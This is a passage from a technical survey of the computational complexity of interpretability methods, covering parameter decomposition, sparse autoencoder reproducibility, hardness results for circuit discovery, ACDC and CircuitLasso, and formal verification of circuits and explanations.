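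Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire were the first to decompose a whole language model in this way, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They used a method called VPD to split all 24 weight matrices outside the embeddings of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into up to 38,912 rank-one pieces. About 10,000 of these pieces ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text.

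VPD requires that removing the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the output. Without this rule, a decomposition could use one component for each training example and reproduce the model perfectly while explaining nothing. Nobody can test every combination, because there are more than 2^9,700 ways to keep or remove nearly 9,800 unneeded pieces. Training therefore uses random combinations and also uses gradient ascent to search for the combinations that change the output most.

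With all the pieces in place, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the needed pieces it was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for damaging combinations, measuring the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. They argue that requiring full robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can exploit random interference from parts of the network that hardly matter, but they admit that they don't know how much robustness is enough.

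Later work reached larger models by relaxing the requirements. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each weight component to a feature of the activations and train the components to reproduce their matrix's output. They omit the training terms that make VPD's pieces independently removable, because these had mixed or negative effects. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, and also decomposed single matrices in Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion).

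Cao and colleagues tested whether components were interpretable by having a language model pick the odd one out of five text examples, so guessing would score 0.2. On the Qwen matrix, their new method scored 0.57 and VPD scored 0.22. With the new method, removing components to suppress a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. They were testing their own method against VPD, which is sensitive to tuning, and this may explain part of the difference. But the results conflict with a forum post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, in which the VPD team called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

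### Does anyone need the minimum?

None of these methods finds a minimum or is designed to prove that it has found one. The hardness of tensor rank may therefore not matter for interpretability, since people want an accurate and useful decomposition, and it makes little difference whether it has 2,048 terms or 1,900.

For many purposes this is right. Someone who wants to predict a classifier's output or edit one behaviour can measure directly how well a decomposition works. The digit classifier needed only a few eigenvectors per digit, and finding them did not require knowing the tensor's rank.

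The argument is weaker when the number of terms is the reason to trust the explanation. For tensor rank, the known hardness results rule out only extremely close approximations. For dictionary learning, Tillmann's theorem also rules out much looser ones, so an efficient method may return codes that are far from the sparsest possible. If the method returns a dictionary that uses 36 atoms per activation, we can't tell from the output whether the best one would use 30 or 3.

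A decomposition with an extra term is also never unique, even when Kruskal's theorem shows that the tensor's shortest decomposition is. Any term u⊗v⊗w in the shortest decomposition can be replaced by the two terms u⊗v⊗w′ and u⊗v⊗(w − w′), for any vector w′. All of the resulting decompositions equal the tensor exactly, so we can't use accuracy to tell which terms are the mechanisms the model really uses.

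A decomposition can also be accurate without being complete. Some researchers hoped that listing all of a model's features would let them verify claims such as "a model will never lie". An incomplete dictionary of features can still be useful for studying the features it contains, but it can't show that the model has no others.

### Whether trained models meet the conditions

The recovery theorems can justify a particular dictionary if trained networks satisfy their assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the data determine a minimal set of features if each data point contains only a few of them and the feature directions are nearly perpendicular. The theorem allows more features than dimensions and doesn't require the number of features to be known.

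The GPT-2 dictionary is far from meeting such conditions. Its autoencoder uses about 36 atoms at a time, while correlation methods for dictionary learning need the number of active atoms to be well under √768, or about 28. Even if 16,896 atoms were spread as evenly as possible in 768 dimensions, their typical overlap would be at least 0.035, and the greedy guarantee from the previous section would cover at most 14 active atoms. The unexplained error is also large compared with the features. If the 36 atoms were perpendicular and contributed equally, each would account for about 2.6 per cent of the activation's squared size, while the autoencoder leaves 6.1 per cent unexplained. The theorems therefore don't guarantee recovery, though it may still work because their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

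A more direct test is to train the autoencoder twice. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two trained autoencoders must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes under assumptions that include small reconstruction errors and codes that are the best fit for the atoms they use. If two accurate autoencoders disagree strongly, they must violate one of the assumptions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They then paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction).

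Training runs shared 42 per cent of about 32,000 features for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 per cent of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these features were easy to interpret, so they weren't simply noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

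Agreement increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries and more active features. Autoencoders with an absolute-value penalty agreed more than the newer kind that keeps a fixed number of active features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier found training robust to the random seed, and Paulo and Belrose attribute such results to smaller dictionaries and the absolute-value penalty.

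The features that change between runs may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next word. Unstable features each have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic model where a true feature occupied several dimensions, different runs found the same subspace but divided it into different directions. This is the same rotation problem as in matrix decomposition, and it suggests that some of the differences between runs are different descriptions of the same structure.

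Eigenvectors of bilinear layers have an advantage here because a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of eigenvectors, up to sign. Any variation between runs must therefore come from the models themselves. Pearce and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between the top eigenvectors of separately trained digit classifiers.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD, a parameter decomposition method, with between half and four times the usual number of pieces available. VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces each time, whereas transcoders (relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a whole MLP layer) used almost all the features they were given. VPD therefore doesn't seem to split its pieces just because more are available, though the pieces themselves could still differ between runs.

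## The complexity of finding circuits

Circuit discovery looks for the few parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. A network with 1,000 neurons has 2^1,000 subsets of neurons, which is too many to test, but a good algorithm may not need to look at most of them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that some versions of the problem have fast algorithms and that many others are hard in the worst case.

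### What the queries ask for

The theorems apply to MLPs whose hidden units compute max(0, z) and whose outputs are 0 or 1. A circuit is a set of neurons together with all the connections between them, and running it means running the network with everything else removed. A query is local if it concerns given inputs and global if it concerns every possible input.

The absolute-value network from the first section can illustrate the queries, although its output isn't limited to 0 and 1. Its hidden units are A = max(0, x), B = max(0, −x) and C = max(0, x − 1), and its output is A + B. When x = 3, the output is 3.

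- A **sufficient circuit** gives the model's output on its own. For x = 3, A is sufficient.
- A **necessary circuit** shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. Every sufficient circuit for x = 3 contains A, so A is also a necessary circuit.
- **Ablation** asks for a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output. Removing A changes it from 3 to 0.
- **Clamping** asks for a small set of neurons that change the output when they are all held at a given value. Holding B at 5 changes the output to 8.
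- **Patching** asks for a small set of neurons that can carry the behaviour over from another input y. These neurons take their activations from y, the others keep theirs from x, and the model has to give its output for y. For y = −7, the set must contain both A and B, because patching B alone gives 10 and patching A alone gives 0.
- **Robustness** asks whether the output stays the same whenever someone removes up to k neurons from a chosen set H. For x = 3 it does if H contains only B and C.
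- **Selective neurons**, which Adolfi and colleagues call gnostic neurons, reach a threshold activation on every example of a concept and stay below it on every counterexample. With a threshold of 0.5, A is selective for positive whole numbers as opposed to negative ones.

Most of the queries come with a limit on the number of neurons. Without one, the whole network would count as a sufficient circuit and explain nothing. The main results are:

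| Query | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σp2-complete |
| Number of such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Necessary circuit of limited size | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ablation or clamping, limited size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching, limited size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Selective neurons | polynomial time | open |
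| Minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit or patch | polynomial time | open |

### A network that encodes a graph

The proof for sufficient circuits starts from the clique problem. Take a graph with vertices a, b, c and d and links ab, ac, bc and cd, and ask whether it has a clique of size 3. The corresponding network has four layers:

1. One input neuron receives a 1 and passes it to every vertex neuron.
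2. Four vertex neurons each output 1.
3. Four link neurons each add the outputs of their two vertex neurons and subtract 1. A link neuron therefore outputs 1 if both its vertex neurons are present and 0 if either is missing.
4. One output neuron adds up the link neurons and subtracts 2. It outputs 1 if the result is positive, which takes at least three active link neurons.

This network has ten neurons and outputs 1. A sufficient circuit with only eight neurons would need the input neuron, the output neuron and three active link neurons, which leaves room for three vertex neurons. Three links among three vertices form a triangle, so an eight-neuron circuit exists exactly when the graph has a clique of size 3. In this example, the circuit consists of the vertex neurons a, b and c, the three link neurons between them, and the input and output neurons. If the four links formed a square instead,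 any three of them would touch all four vertices, so the smallest sufficient circuit would have nine neurons.

For a clique of size k, the output neuron subtracts k(k − 1)/2 − 1, and the size limit is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2. Graphs with fewer than k(k − 1)/2 links can't contain the clique, so there is no need to build a network for them. A fast method for finding small sufficient circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly, which makes the circuit problem NP-hard. The problem is also in NP, because anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it once.

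The same construction shows that counting small sufficient circuits is hard. The count would be useful because a heuristic might easily find such a circuit if the network had many. In the network above, each clique of size k corresponds to exactly one circuit of the permitted size, so counting the circuits means counting the cliques, which is #P-hard.

### Why shallow networks and small circuits don't help

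The network built from a graph has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and connection weights of 1, however large the graph is. The biases and the size of the circuit depend only on k, the clique size. A method whose running time grew faster than polynomially only in some combination of these quantities would show that clique is fixed-parameter tractable, so finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard for all of these parameters together.

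Only the width of the layers grows with the graph, and the difficulty is in choosing neurons within a wide layer. Knowing that a circuit is small doesn't make it easy to find, since there are about 2.4 × 10^19 ways to choose eight neurons out of 1,000. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the total number of neurons, or depth and width together, but this only means that one can try every subset of neurons when the network is small.

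Patching is W[2]-hard even when depth and the number of patched neurons are small, and W[2] is believed to be harder than W[1]. Robustness, by contrast, is tractable when H is small. If H has 20 neurons, checking every subset takes about a million runs for one input, however large the rest of the network is. For the global version, the number of input neurons must also be small, so that one can try every input.

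### Circuits that must work on every input

In the clique network, the only other input is 0, for which every circuit outputs 0, as the full network does. An eight-neuron circuit that works for the input 1 is therefore also globally faithful, so the same proof shows that the global problem is NP-hard. To prove that it is Σp2-complete, Adolfi and colleagues needed a network in which many possible inputs matter.

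The hardness proofs start from logical formulas such as "x, or not-x, or (x and y)", which is true for all values of x and y. It stays true for all values if only the first two terms are kept. Deciding whether some k terms of such a formula are enough to keep it always true is Σp2-hard, even when each term has only three literals.

For each variable, the network has an input neuron and a pair of neurons for the variable and its negation. It also has two neurons for each term, and it outputs 1 if at least one term is true. Another neuron switches off all the terms unless every active variable neuron is present, so a globally faithful circuit can be made smaller only by dropping terms, not variables. The terms it keeps must still cover every input.

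Because the local problem is NP-complete, anyone who wants an exact answer can efficiently translate it into a satisfiability formula and run a modern solver. No such translation exists for the global problem unless NP equals Σp2, which researchers don't expect.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified model matches the original on test data but fails on other inputs. A simpler explanation is that testing a circuit only on a dataset provides no evidence about other inputs, which would be true even if globally faithful circuits were easy to find. The complexity gap explains why researchers can't expect to fix the problem with a fast method that works for every network.

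### Which approximations the theorems exclude

Few people need the smallest circuit, so the hardness of approximation matters more in practice. One kind of guarantee is a fixed margin, such as at most ten neurons more than necessary. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, rule this out with a padding argument. They build a larger network from eleven copies of the part that encodes the graph, connected so that a sufficient circuit has to contain a solution for every copy. If the circuit has at most ten superfluous neurons, at least one copy has none, and the smallest circuit of the original network can be read from that copy.

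The theorems also rule out a weaker goal, a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which is a family of fast methods that come within any chosen percentage of the smallest circuit's size. The proof turns a graph with V vertices and E links into a network with V + 2E + 2 neurons, and it requires every neuron in a circuit to have an incoming connection from within the circuit. The smallest sufficient circuit then contains the input and output neurons, all 2E neurons for the links, and one neuron for each vertex in the smallest vertex cover.

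This bound is weak. The 2E compulsory neurons shrink the 145/144 gap for vertex cover from the first section, so the argument rules out only fast methods that always come within about 0.1 per cent of the smallest circuit's size (a factor of 1 + 1/1008). If every vertex has a link, the whole network is less than twice the size of its smallest sufficient circuit. The clique networks don't give a much stronger bound, because removing unneeded neurons one by one always leaves a circuit less than three times the size of the smallest. Neither proof rules out a fast method that always comes within a factor of three, which would be good enough for many purposes.

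The results are much stronger for necessary circuits and patching. Necessary circuits encode the hitting set problem, which asks for a few elements that include at least one from every set in a collection. No polynomial-time method approximates its smallest solution within any constant factor, unless P = NP. Patching encodes a similar problem about graphs, and the same holds unless FPT = W[1]. Under that assumption, for example, no polynomial-time method can always find a patch that uses at most 100 times as many neurons as necessary.

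Adolfi and colleagues also exclude three kinds of probabilistic guarantee for the hard queries, under standard assumptions:

- a fast method that is wrong on only a small number of networks of each size;
- a fast randomised method that is right with high probability on every network;
- a method that is always right and is fast with high probability.

The first of these is not a statement about typical networks. There are exponentially many networks of each size, so a method could be wrong on a large number of them and still be right on almost all.

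### Queries with fast algorithms

Finding selective neurons is easy because each neuron can be tested separately. One runs the network on all the examples and counterexamples, compares every activation with the threshold, and counts the neurons that pass.

Adolfi and colleagues relax the minimality requirement for sufficient circuits. In a minimal circuit, no set of neurons can be removed without losing the behaviour, so every neuron is a breaking point. A quasi-minimal circuit must reproduce the behaviour and contain at least one known breaking point, but it may also contain any number of superfluous neurons.

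A binary search finds such a circuit:

1. Put the neurons in any order, for example by an estimate of their importance, with the least important first.
2. Consider the sequence of networks that results from removing none of the neurons, then the first, then the first two, and so on. The full network works, and the empty one is assumed to fail.
3. Test the network halfway between the last one known to work and the first one known to fail.
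4. Repeat until a working network and a failing one are next to each other. Return the working network, with the neuron that separates the two as the breaking point.

For 1,000 neurons, the search takes about ten runs. It works even if the behaviour disappears and returns several times along the sequence, because it always keeps one working end and one failing end. For patching, the sequence starts with no neurons patched and ends with all of them patched.

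The search order strongly affects the result. If the order for the ten-neuron clique network begins with vertex d, link cd and vertex a, the search tests the network with five, then two, then three neurons removed, and returns the eight-neuron circuit with a as its breaking point. If a comes first, every test fails, and the search returns the whole network with a as its breaking point. Both answers are correct quasi-minimal circuits, but the second is useless as an explanation.

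A greedy method can do better and still run in polynomial time. It removes any single neuron whose removal preserves the output, repeats this on the smaller circuit, and stops when no such neuron is left. For 1,000 neurons this takes at most about 500,000 runs per input, and every neuron in the final circuit is a breaking point. The circuit may still not be minimal, because effects can cancel. If two neurons contribute 3 and −3 to an output, removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not. The greedy method therefore doesn't settle the problem of finding minimal circuits of any size, which the table lists as open.

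The greedy method can also end with a circuit much larger than the smallest one. Suppose a graph has a clique of size 10 and, elsewhere, 45 links that share no vertices. In the network for k = 10, the clique gives a sufficient circuit with 57 neurons. The 45 links give one with 137, because they need 90 vertex neurons instead of 10. Both circuits are minimal, so a method that reaches the larger one can't improve it by removing neurons.

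### ACDC and the easier problem

The best-known automated method for finding circuits in transformers is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues designed it to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). A user chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that show it, and a matching set of corrupted prompts that don't. The model's attention heads and MLP layers form a graph, and the candidate circuit starts as the whole graph.

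ACDC goes through the graph from the output back to the input. At each component, it takes each incoming connection in turn and replaces the activation passing along it with the one from the corrupted prompt. It then measures the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had found. ACDC also recovered all five types of component in the manual circuit.

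The method was less reliable elsewhere. On two small transformers that implement known algorithms, it performed poorly when it patched in corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. In one case, the order in which it tried the connections changed the result. It also tended to miss attention heads that work against the correct answer, because removing them doesn't hurt performance. Conmy and colleagues point out that the circuits found by hand and used for comparison may contain unnecessary connections and lack important ones.

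Adolfi and colleagues attribute this mixed record to the kind of circuit ACDC is suited to finding. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problem of finding a minimal sufficient circuit of limited size. They argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which share some of the useful properties of minimal ones. On this view, its circuits can be unfaithful because polynomial-time algorithms cannot achieve global faithfulness, and too large because a quasi-minimal circuit may contain many superfluous parts. They give the same explanation for the large differences in ACDC's performance between tasks and settings.

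The argument fits what researchers have observed, but the way ACDC works explains the same failures more directly. ACDC applies its threshold to each removal separately, so small increases in divergence can add up. With τ = 0.01, almost 32,000 removals could in principle raise the divergence by more than 300, so ACDC doesn't guarantee faithfulness even on its own prompts. It also usually makes only one pass, and a connection that mattered when ACDC tested it may be superfluous after later removals. Both problems would arise even in networks whose smallest circuits another method could easily find.

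### From constructed networks to trained ones

In the theorems, each unit is a neuron, whereas ACDC usually works with attention heads and whole MLP layers. The reductions don't cover these larger units, so they don't show that searching over them is hard. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, which have about 10^47 subsets, but a search over that many subsets isn't necessarily hard. Adolfi and colleagues say only that the results bear on neuron-level circuits in transformers, because transformers contain MLPs.

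Many of the constructions also use binary inputs and outputs. The inputs matter little, since one can give them a weight of zero and set the biases so that the network doesn't depend on them. Adolfi and colleagues think the difficulty comes from choosing a subset of neurons, which is still necessary. It is less clear whether the problem stays as hard if a circuit's output only has to be close to the model's. They note that continuous values make some problems much easier and leave others just as hard. Linear programming, for example, has polynomial-time algorithms but becomes NP-complete when the variables must be 0 or 1. Finding the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points, however, is NP-hard whether the lines can run in any direction or only horizontally and vertically.

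The most important limitation is that the networks in the proofs were not trained. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks could have a benign structure that makes their circuits easier to find, but write that the evidence so far "speaks against this". They also write that experiments suggest worst-case analysis "captures a lower bound on real-world complexity". For the second claim they cite three 2024 papers, by Friedman and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues. They describe these papers as finding that simplified models matched the original on familiar inputs but failed to generalise, and that discovery methods often returned circuits that were unfaithful, not minimal, or without the expected effects on behaviour.

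The reported failures of heuristics are weak evidence that trained networks are hard instances. The worst case is by definition an upper limit on the difficulty of real instances, so calling it a lower bound for trained networks is an empirical claim. A heuristic can fail because the instance is hard, but also because the heuristic is poor, the test data are too narrow, or the behaviour has no small circuit. The reported failures don't show which of these is the cause. A better test would be to find the smallest local circuits in trained networks with an exact solver and measure how running time grows with network size.

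More recent work has reduced the computation needed to find circuits. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes CircuitLasso, which records the activations of many components while the model processes a set of inputs, without intervening on the model. It then predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights pushes most of them to zero, and the remaining ones form the circuit. Fitting the weights is a convex problem, so an algorithm can approach the best solution without getting stuck in a worse local one.

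Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 synthetic cases with known circuits, and on a real task in which a model completes a sentence with the right person's name. They counted the connections on which the recovered and reference circuits differed. CircuitLasso was about as accurate as the leading patching-based methods and much faster. The speed matters most for features from sparse autoencoders. With 16,896 features per layer, as in the GPT-2 dictionaries of the previous section, a single pair of layers has about 285 million possible connections, and testing each one with a separate intervention would be far too slow.

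These results show that a fast method can recover useful circuits in some networks, but they don't refute the claim that trained networks are hard. Matching other heuristics isn't the same as finding the smallest circuit, and most test cases were synthetic. CircuitLasso also addresses a different problem, finding a sparse map of which components depend on which, and Yin and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

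Redundancy is one candidate for a benign structure. If a model has many circuits for the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one. But Adolfi and colleagues point out that these circuits may be competing explanations, and someone who finds one has no reason to think it is the only one.

### Many circuits in one small network

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can find several different circuits for the same language model behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis. In a large model, this could be because the search is incomplete. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this problem by studying networks small enough to search completely.

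One of their networks has two hidden layers with three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If each layer connects only to the next, the network has 18 connections and therefore 262,144 subsets of connections, few enough for a computer to test them all. XOR has only four inputs of zeros and ones, so a circuit that is right on all four is faithful on every such input.

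One way to explain a model's behaviour is to find a circuit that reproduces it and then interpret the circuit's neurons as logic gates. The interpretation is consistent if each neuron's activation matches the value of its gate for every input. In tests of this method, many different circuits reproduced XOR perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations.

Some of this variety is unsurprising, because adding a superfluous neuron to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, and the full network always counts as one. Preferring smaller circuits would remove many of these, but it would still leave different interpretations of the same neurons.

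The second approach starts with a candidate algorithm. XOR can be computed as "x or y, but not both", or as "x and not y, or y and not x", and the two have different intermediate steps. For each algorithm, Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that could represent those steps. They then copied a group's activations from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. This test is stricter than comparing outputs because it concerns what happens inside the network. Even so, they tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, each in several places in the network.

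More computing power wouldn't solve this problem, because the search was already exhaustive. Even if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm for finding circuits could return one of many explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or change a model's behaviour may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably, but finding out which algorithm the network really uses requires stricter criteria, or several independent kinds of evidence for the same explanation.

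## The cost of checking an explanation on every input

Checking whether an explanation fits a network on every input is a coNP problem, since one counterexample is enough to refute the explanation. Testing every input is infeasible because even black-and-white images with 784 pixels allow 2^784 inputs, so being certain requires reasoning about the weights.

### Verifying a property of a network

In network verification, a user specifies a range of inputs and a kind of output that should never occur, and a program called a verifier decides whether any input in the range produces such an output. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for networks whose hidden units compute max(0, z). Deciding whether every input in the range avoids such an output is therefore coNP-complete.

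The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed bad input by running the network on it. To show that it is NP-hard, one can translate a 3-SAT formula into a network. A short version of the argument goes like this:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and "not-x" becomes 1 − x.
2. Each clause becomes the sum of its entries, capped at 1. This takes one hidden unit, since the capped sum equals 1 − max(0, 1 − sum).
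3. For each variable, two more hidden units compute |x − ½|, much like the absolute-value network in the first section. This term reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1.
4. The output adds everything up. With n variables and m clauses, it can reach m + n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

For the formula "(x or y) and (not-x or not-y)", the inputs x = 1 and y = 0 give the maximum output of 3. The inputs x = y = ½ also bring both clause terms to 1, but the total is only 2. If a formula can't be satisfied, the output never exceeds m + n/2 − 1, so allowing a small error in the output doesn't make the problem easier. The network has only one hidden layer, so the difficulty doesn't require depth.

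"The output never reaches 3" is a short, clear description of a network, but confirming such descriptions for every network of this kind requires solving the unsatisfiability problem.

Verifiers calculate bounds on a network's output. Suppose the input to the absolute-value network lies between −1 and 1. Its units max(0, x) and max(0, −x) each range from 0 to 1, so a simple bound on their sum is 2, although the true maximum is 1. If the verifier splits the range at 0, one of the two units is always off in each half, and the bound becomes exact. In the worst case, this method, called branch and bound, doubles the number of pieces with every hidden unit, but good bounds often make most of the splits unnecessary. Modern verifiers such as α,β-CROWN bound each unit's output between two linear functions of the input, which is tighter than using separate ranges.

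### Explaining a decision by its input features

One can explain a model's decision by the input features that determine it, without looking inside the model. A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values, if altered, could change the decision.

Suppose a linear classifier answers "yes" when 4a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 5, where each feature is 0 or 1. If all four are 1, then a and b form a sufficient reason, because they contribute 7 on their own. They also form a contrastive reason, because setting both to 0 leaves only 3. No single feature is either kind of reason. Finding the smallest reasons is easy for linear classifiers. An algorithm can rank the features by how much changing them could lower the total, then take them from the top until fixing them guarantees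 the decision or changing them reverses it.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf with an answer. Barceló and colleagues proved this in 2020, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) recount in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. To guarantee a "yes", the fixed features must rule out every "no" leaf. A feature rules out a "no" leaf if the leaf's path disagrees with the input on that feature, so this is the hitting set problem from the previous section, with one set of features for each "no" leaf. Contrastive reasons are easy to find for trees, because one can go through the "no" leaves and choose the one that requires the fewest changes.

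For neural networks, even checking a proposed sufficient reason is a coNP problem. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σp2-hard. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is NP-hard.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied sets of features that determine a model's decision on every input, not just one. Such a set, called a global sufficient reason, must include every feature that ever changes the decision, so there is only one minimal set. In a decision tree, we can find these features by comparing pairs of leaves with different answers. Finding them in a linear classifier is much harder. Feature d above matters only because the other weights can add up to exactly 4, and deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is NP-complete.

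| Task | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason for one decision | NP-hard | polynomial time | Σp2-hard |
| Smallest contrastive reason for one decision | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason for all decisions | polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A model that people find easy to read can still be hard to explain in a precise sense. Whether local or global explanations are harder depends on the model.

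Strict guarantees also tend to produce long explanations. In the linear example, each of the four features matters for some input, so the global sufficient reason contains all four. A looser guarantee requires only that the decision stay the same with probability at least δ when the other features are random. In 2021 Wäldchen and colleagues showed that loosening the guarantee makes the problem harder in the worst case. For classifiers written as logical formulas, finding a smallest such reason is hard for NP^PP, a class of search problems in which even checking a candidate can require counting.

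Allowing for probability also makes the usual greedy search unreliable. For the classifier "not-x or y" and the input x = y = 1, the answer is "yes" with probability ¾ if both features are random, but only ½ if x is fixed at 1 and y is random. Fixing more features can therefore make an explanation worse, so a search that removes one feature at a time may stop at a set from which it could still remove several at once. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding a set from which no features can be removed, singly or together, is NP-hard even for decision trees.

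Bassan and colleagues prove that averaging the probability over all inputs removes the problem. In the example, the average is 0.625 with no features fixed, 0.75 with x fixed, and 1 with both fixed. The average never falls when more features are fixed, so the greedy search always ends with a set from which nothing more can be removed. If the average is over a finite dataset, this search is fast for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. With independent features, another greedy method finds global contrastive reasons whose size is within a factor of order ln N of the smallest, where N is the number of examples in the dataset. For a single decision, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

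These results don't make it easy to check an explanation on every input, because the fast algorithms for networks only need to run the model on the examples in the dataset, and their guarantee covers only those examples. The guarantee can also be trivial. If a measurement has a different exact value for every example, fixing that value identifies the example, so the measurement alone counts as a perfect sufficient reason for the whole dataset.

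### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan apply verification to circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use a small network to distinguish four meanings of "minimal". The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. Its output is the XOR of all six, which equals x₂ because the other contributions cancel. A circuit counts as faithful if the XOR of its components equals x₂ on every input.

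- **Quasi-minimal:** removing some component breaks the circuit. The whole network qualifies, because it needs v₁, although v₆ is superfluous.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component breaks it. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} qualifies, but v₂ and v₃ cancel, so one can still remove both together.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of components breaks it. This is true of {v₂, v₄}, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂.
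- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit has fewer components. Here that is {v₁}.

Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, …, v₅} as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but by their definitions it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.

The fast searches from the previous section, which find quasi-minimal and locally minimal circuits, work with any test of faithfulness. But if the test has to cover a continuous range of inputs, each step requires a verification query instead of a single run.

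### Comparing a circuit with its model

Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, but checking faithfulness requires comparing two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They fix the values of the copy's missing components and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance δ.

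Whether a circuit matches a network can depend on the range of inputs checked. A verifier could prove that the circuit max(0, x) matches the absolute-value network for every x between 0.3 and 0.7, but between −0.5 and 1.5 their outputs can differ by up to 0.5.

A second version of the encoding tests whether a circuit depends on the values chosen for the missing components. The full model processes another input from a permitted range, and its activations replace those of the missing components in the copy. The verifier must check every set of replacement values that some input in the range could produce.

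Verifying both properties together can give a stronger kind of minimality. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes the circuit fail. The XOR network's test isn't monotonic, because {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} fails. With a monotonic test, one greedy pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. If removing a component breaks the circuit early in the search, removing it from any smaller circuit would also break that circuit, so each component needs to be tried only once.

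Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined test is monotonic under two conditions. The range of inputs that supplies replacement values must include the range on which the circuit is tested, and a single input in that larger range must be able to produce any mixture of activations taken from different inputs in it. The second condition is very demanding. The absolute-value network violates it if the larger range contains both −1 and 1, because max(0, x) is 1 for x = 1 and max(0, −x) is 1 for x = −1, but no input makes both equal to 1.

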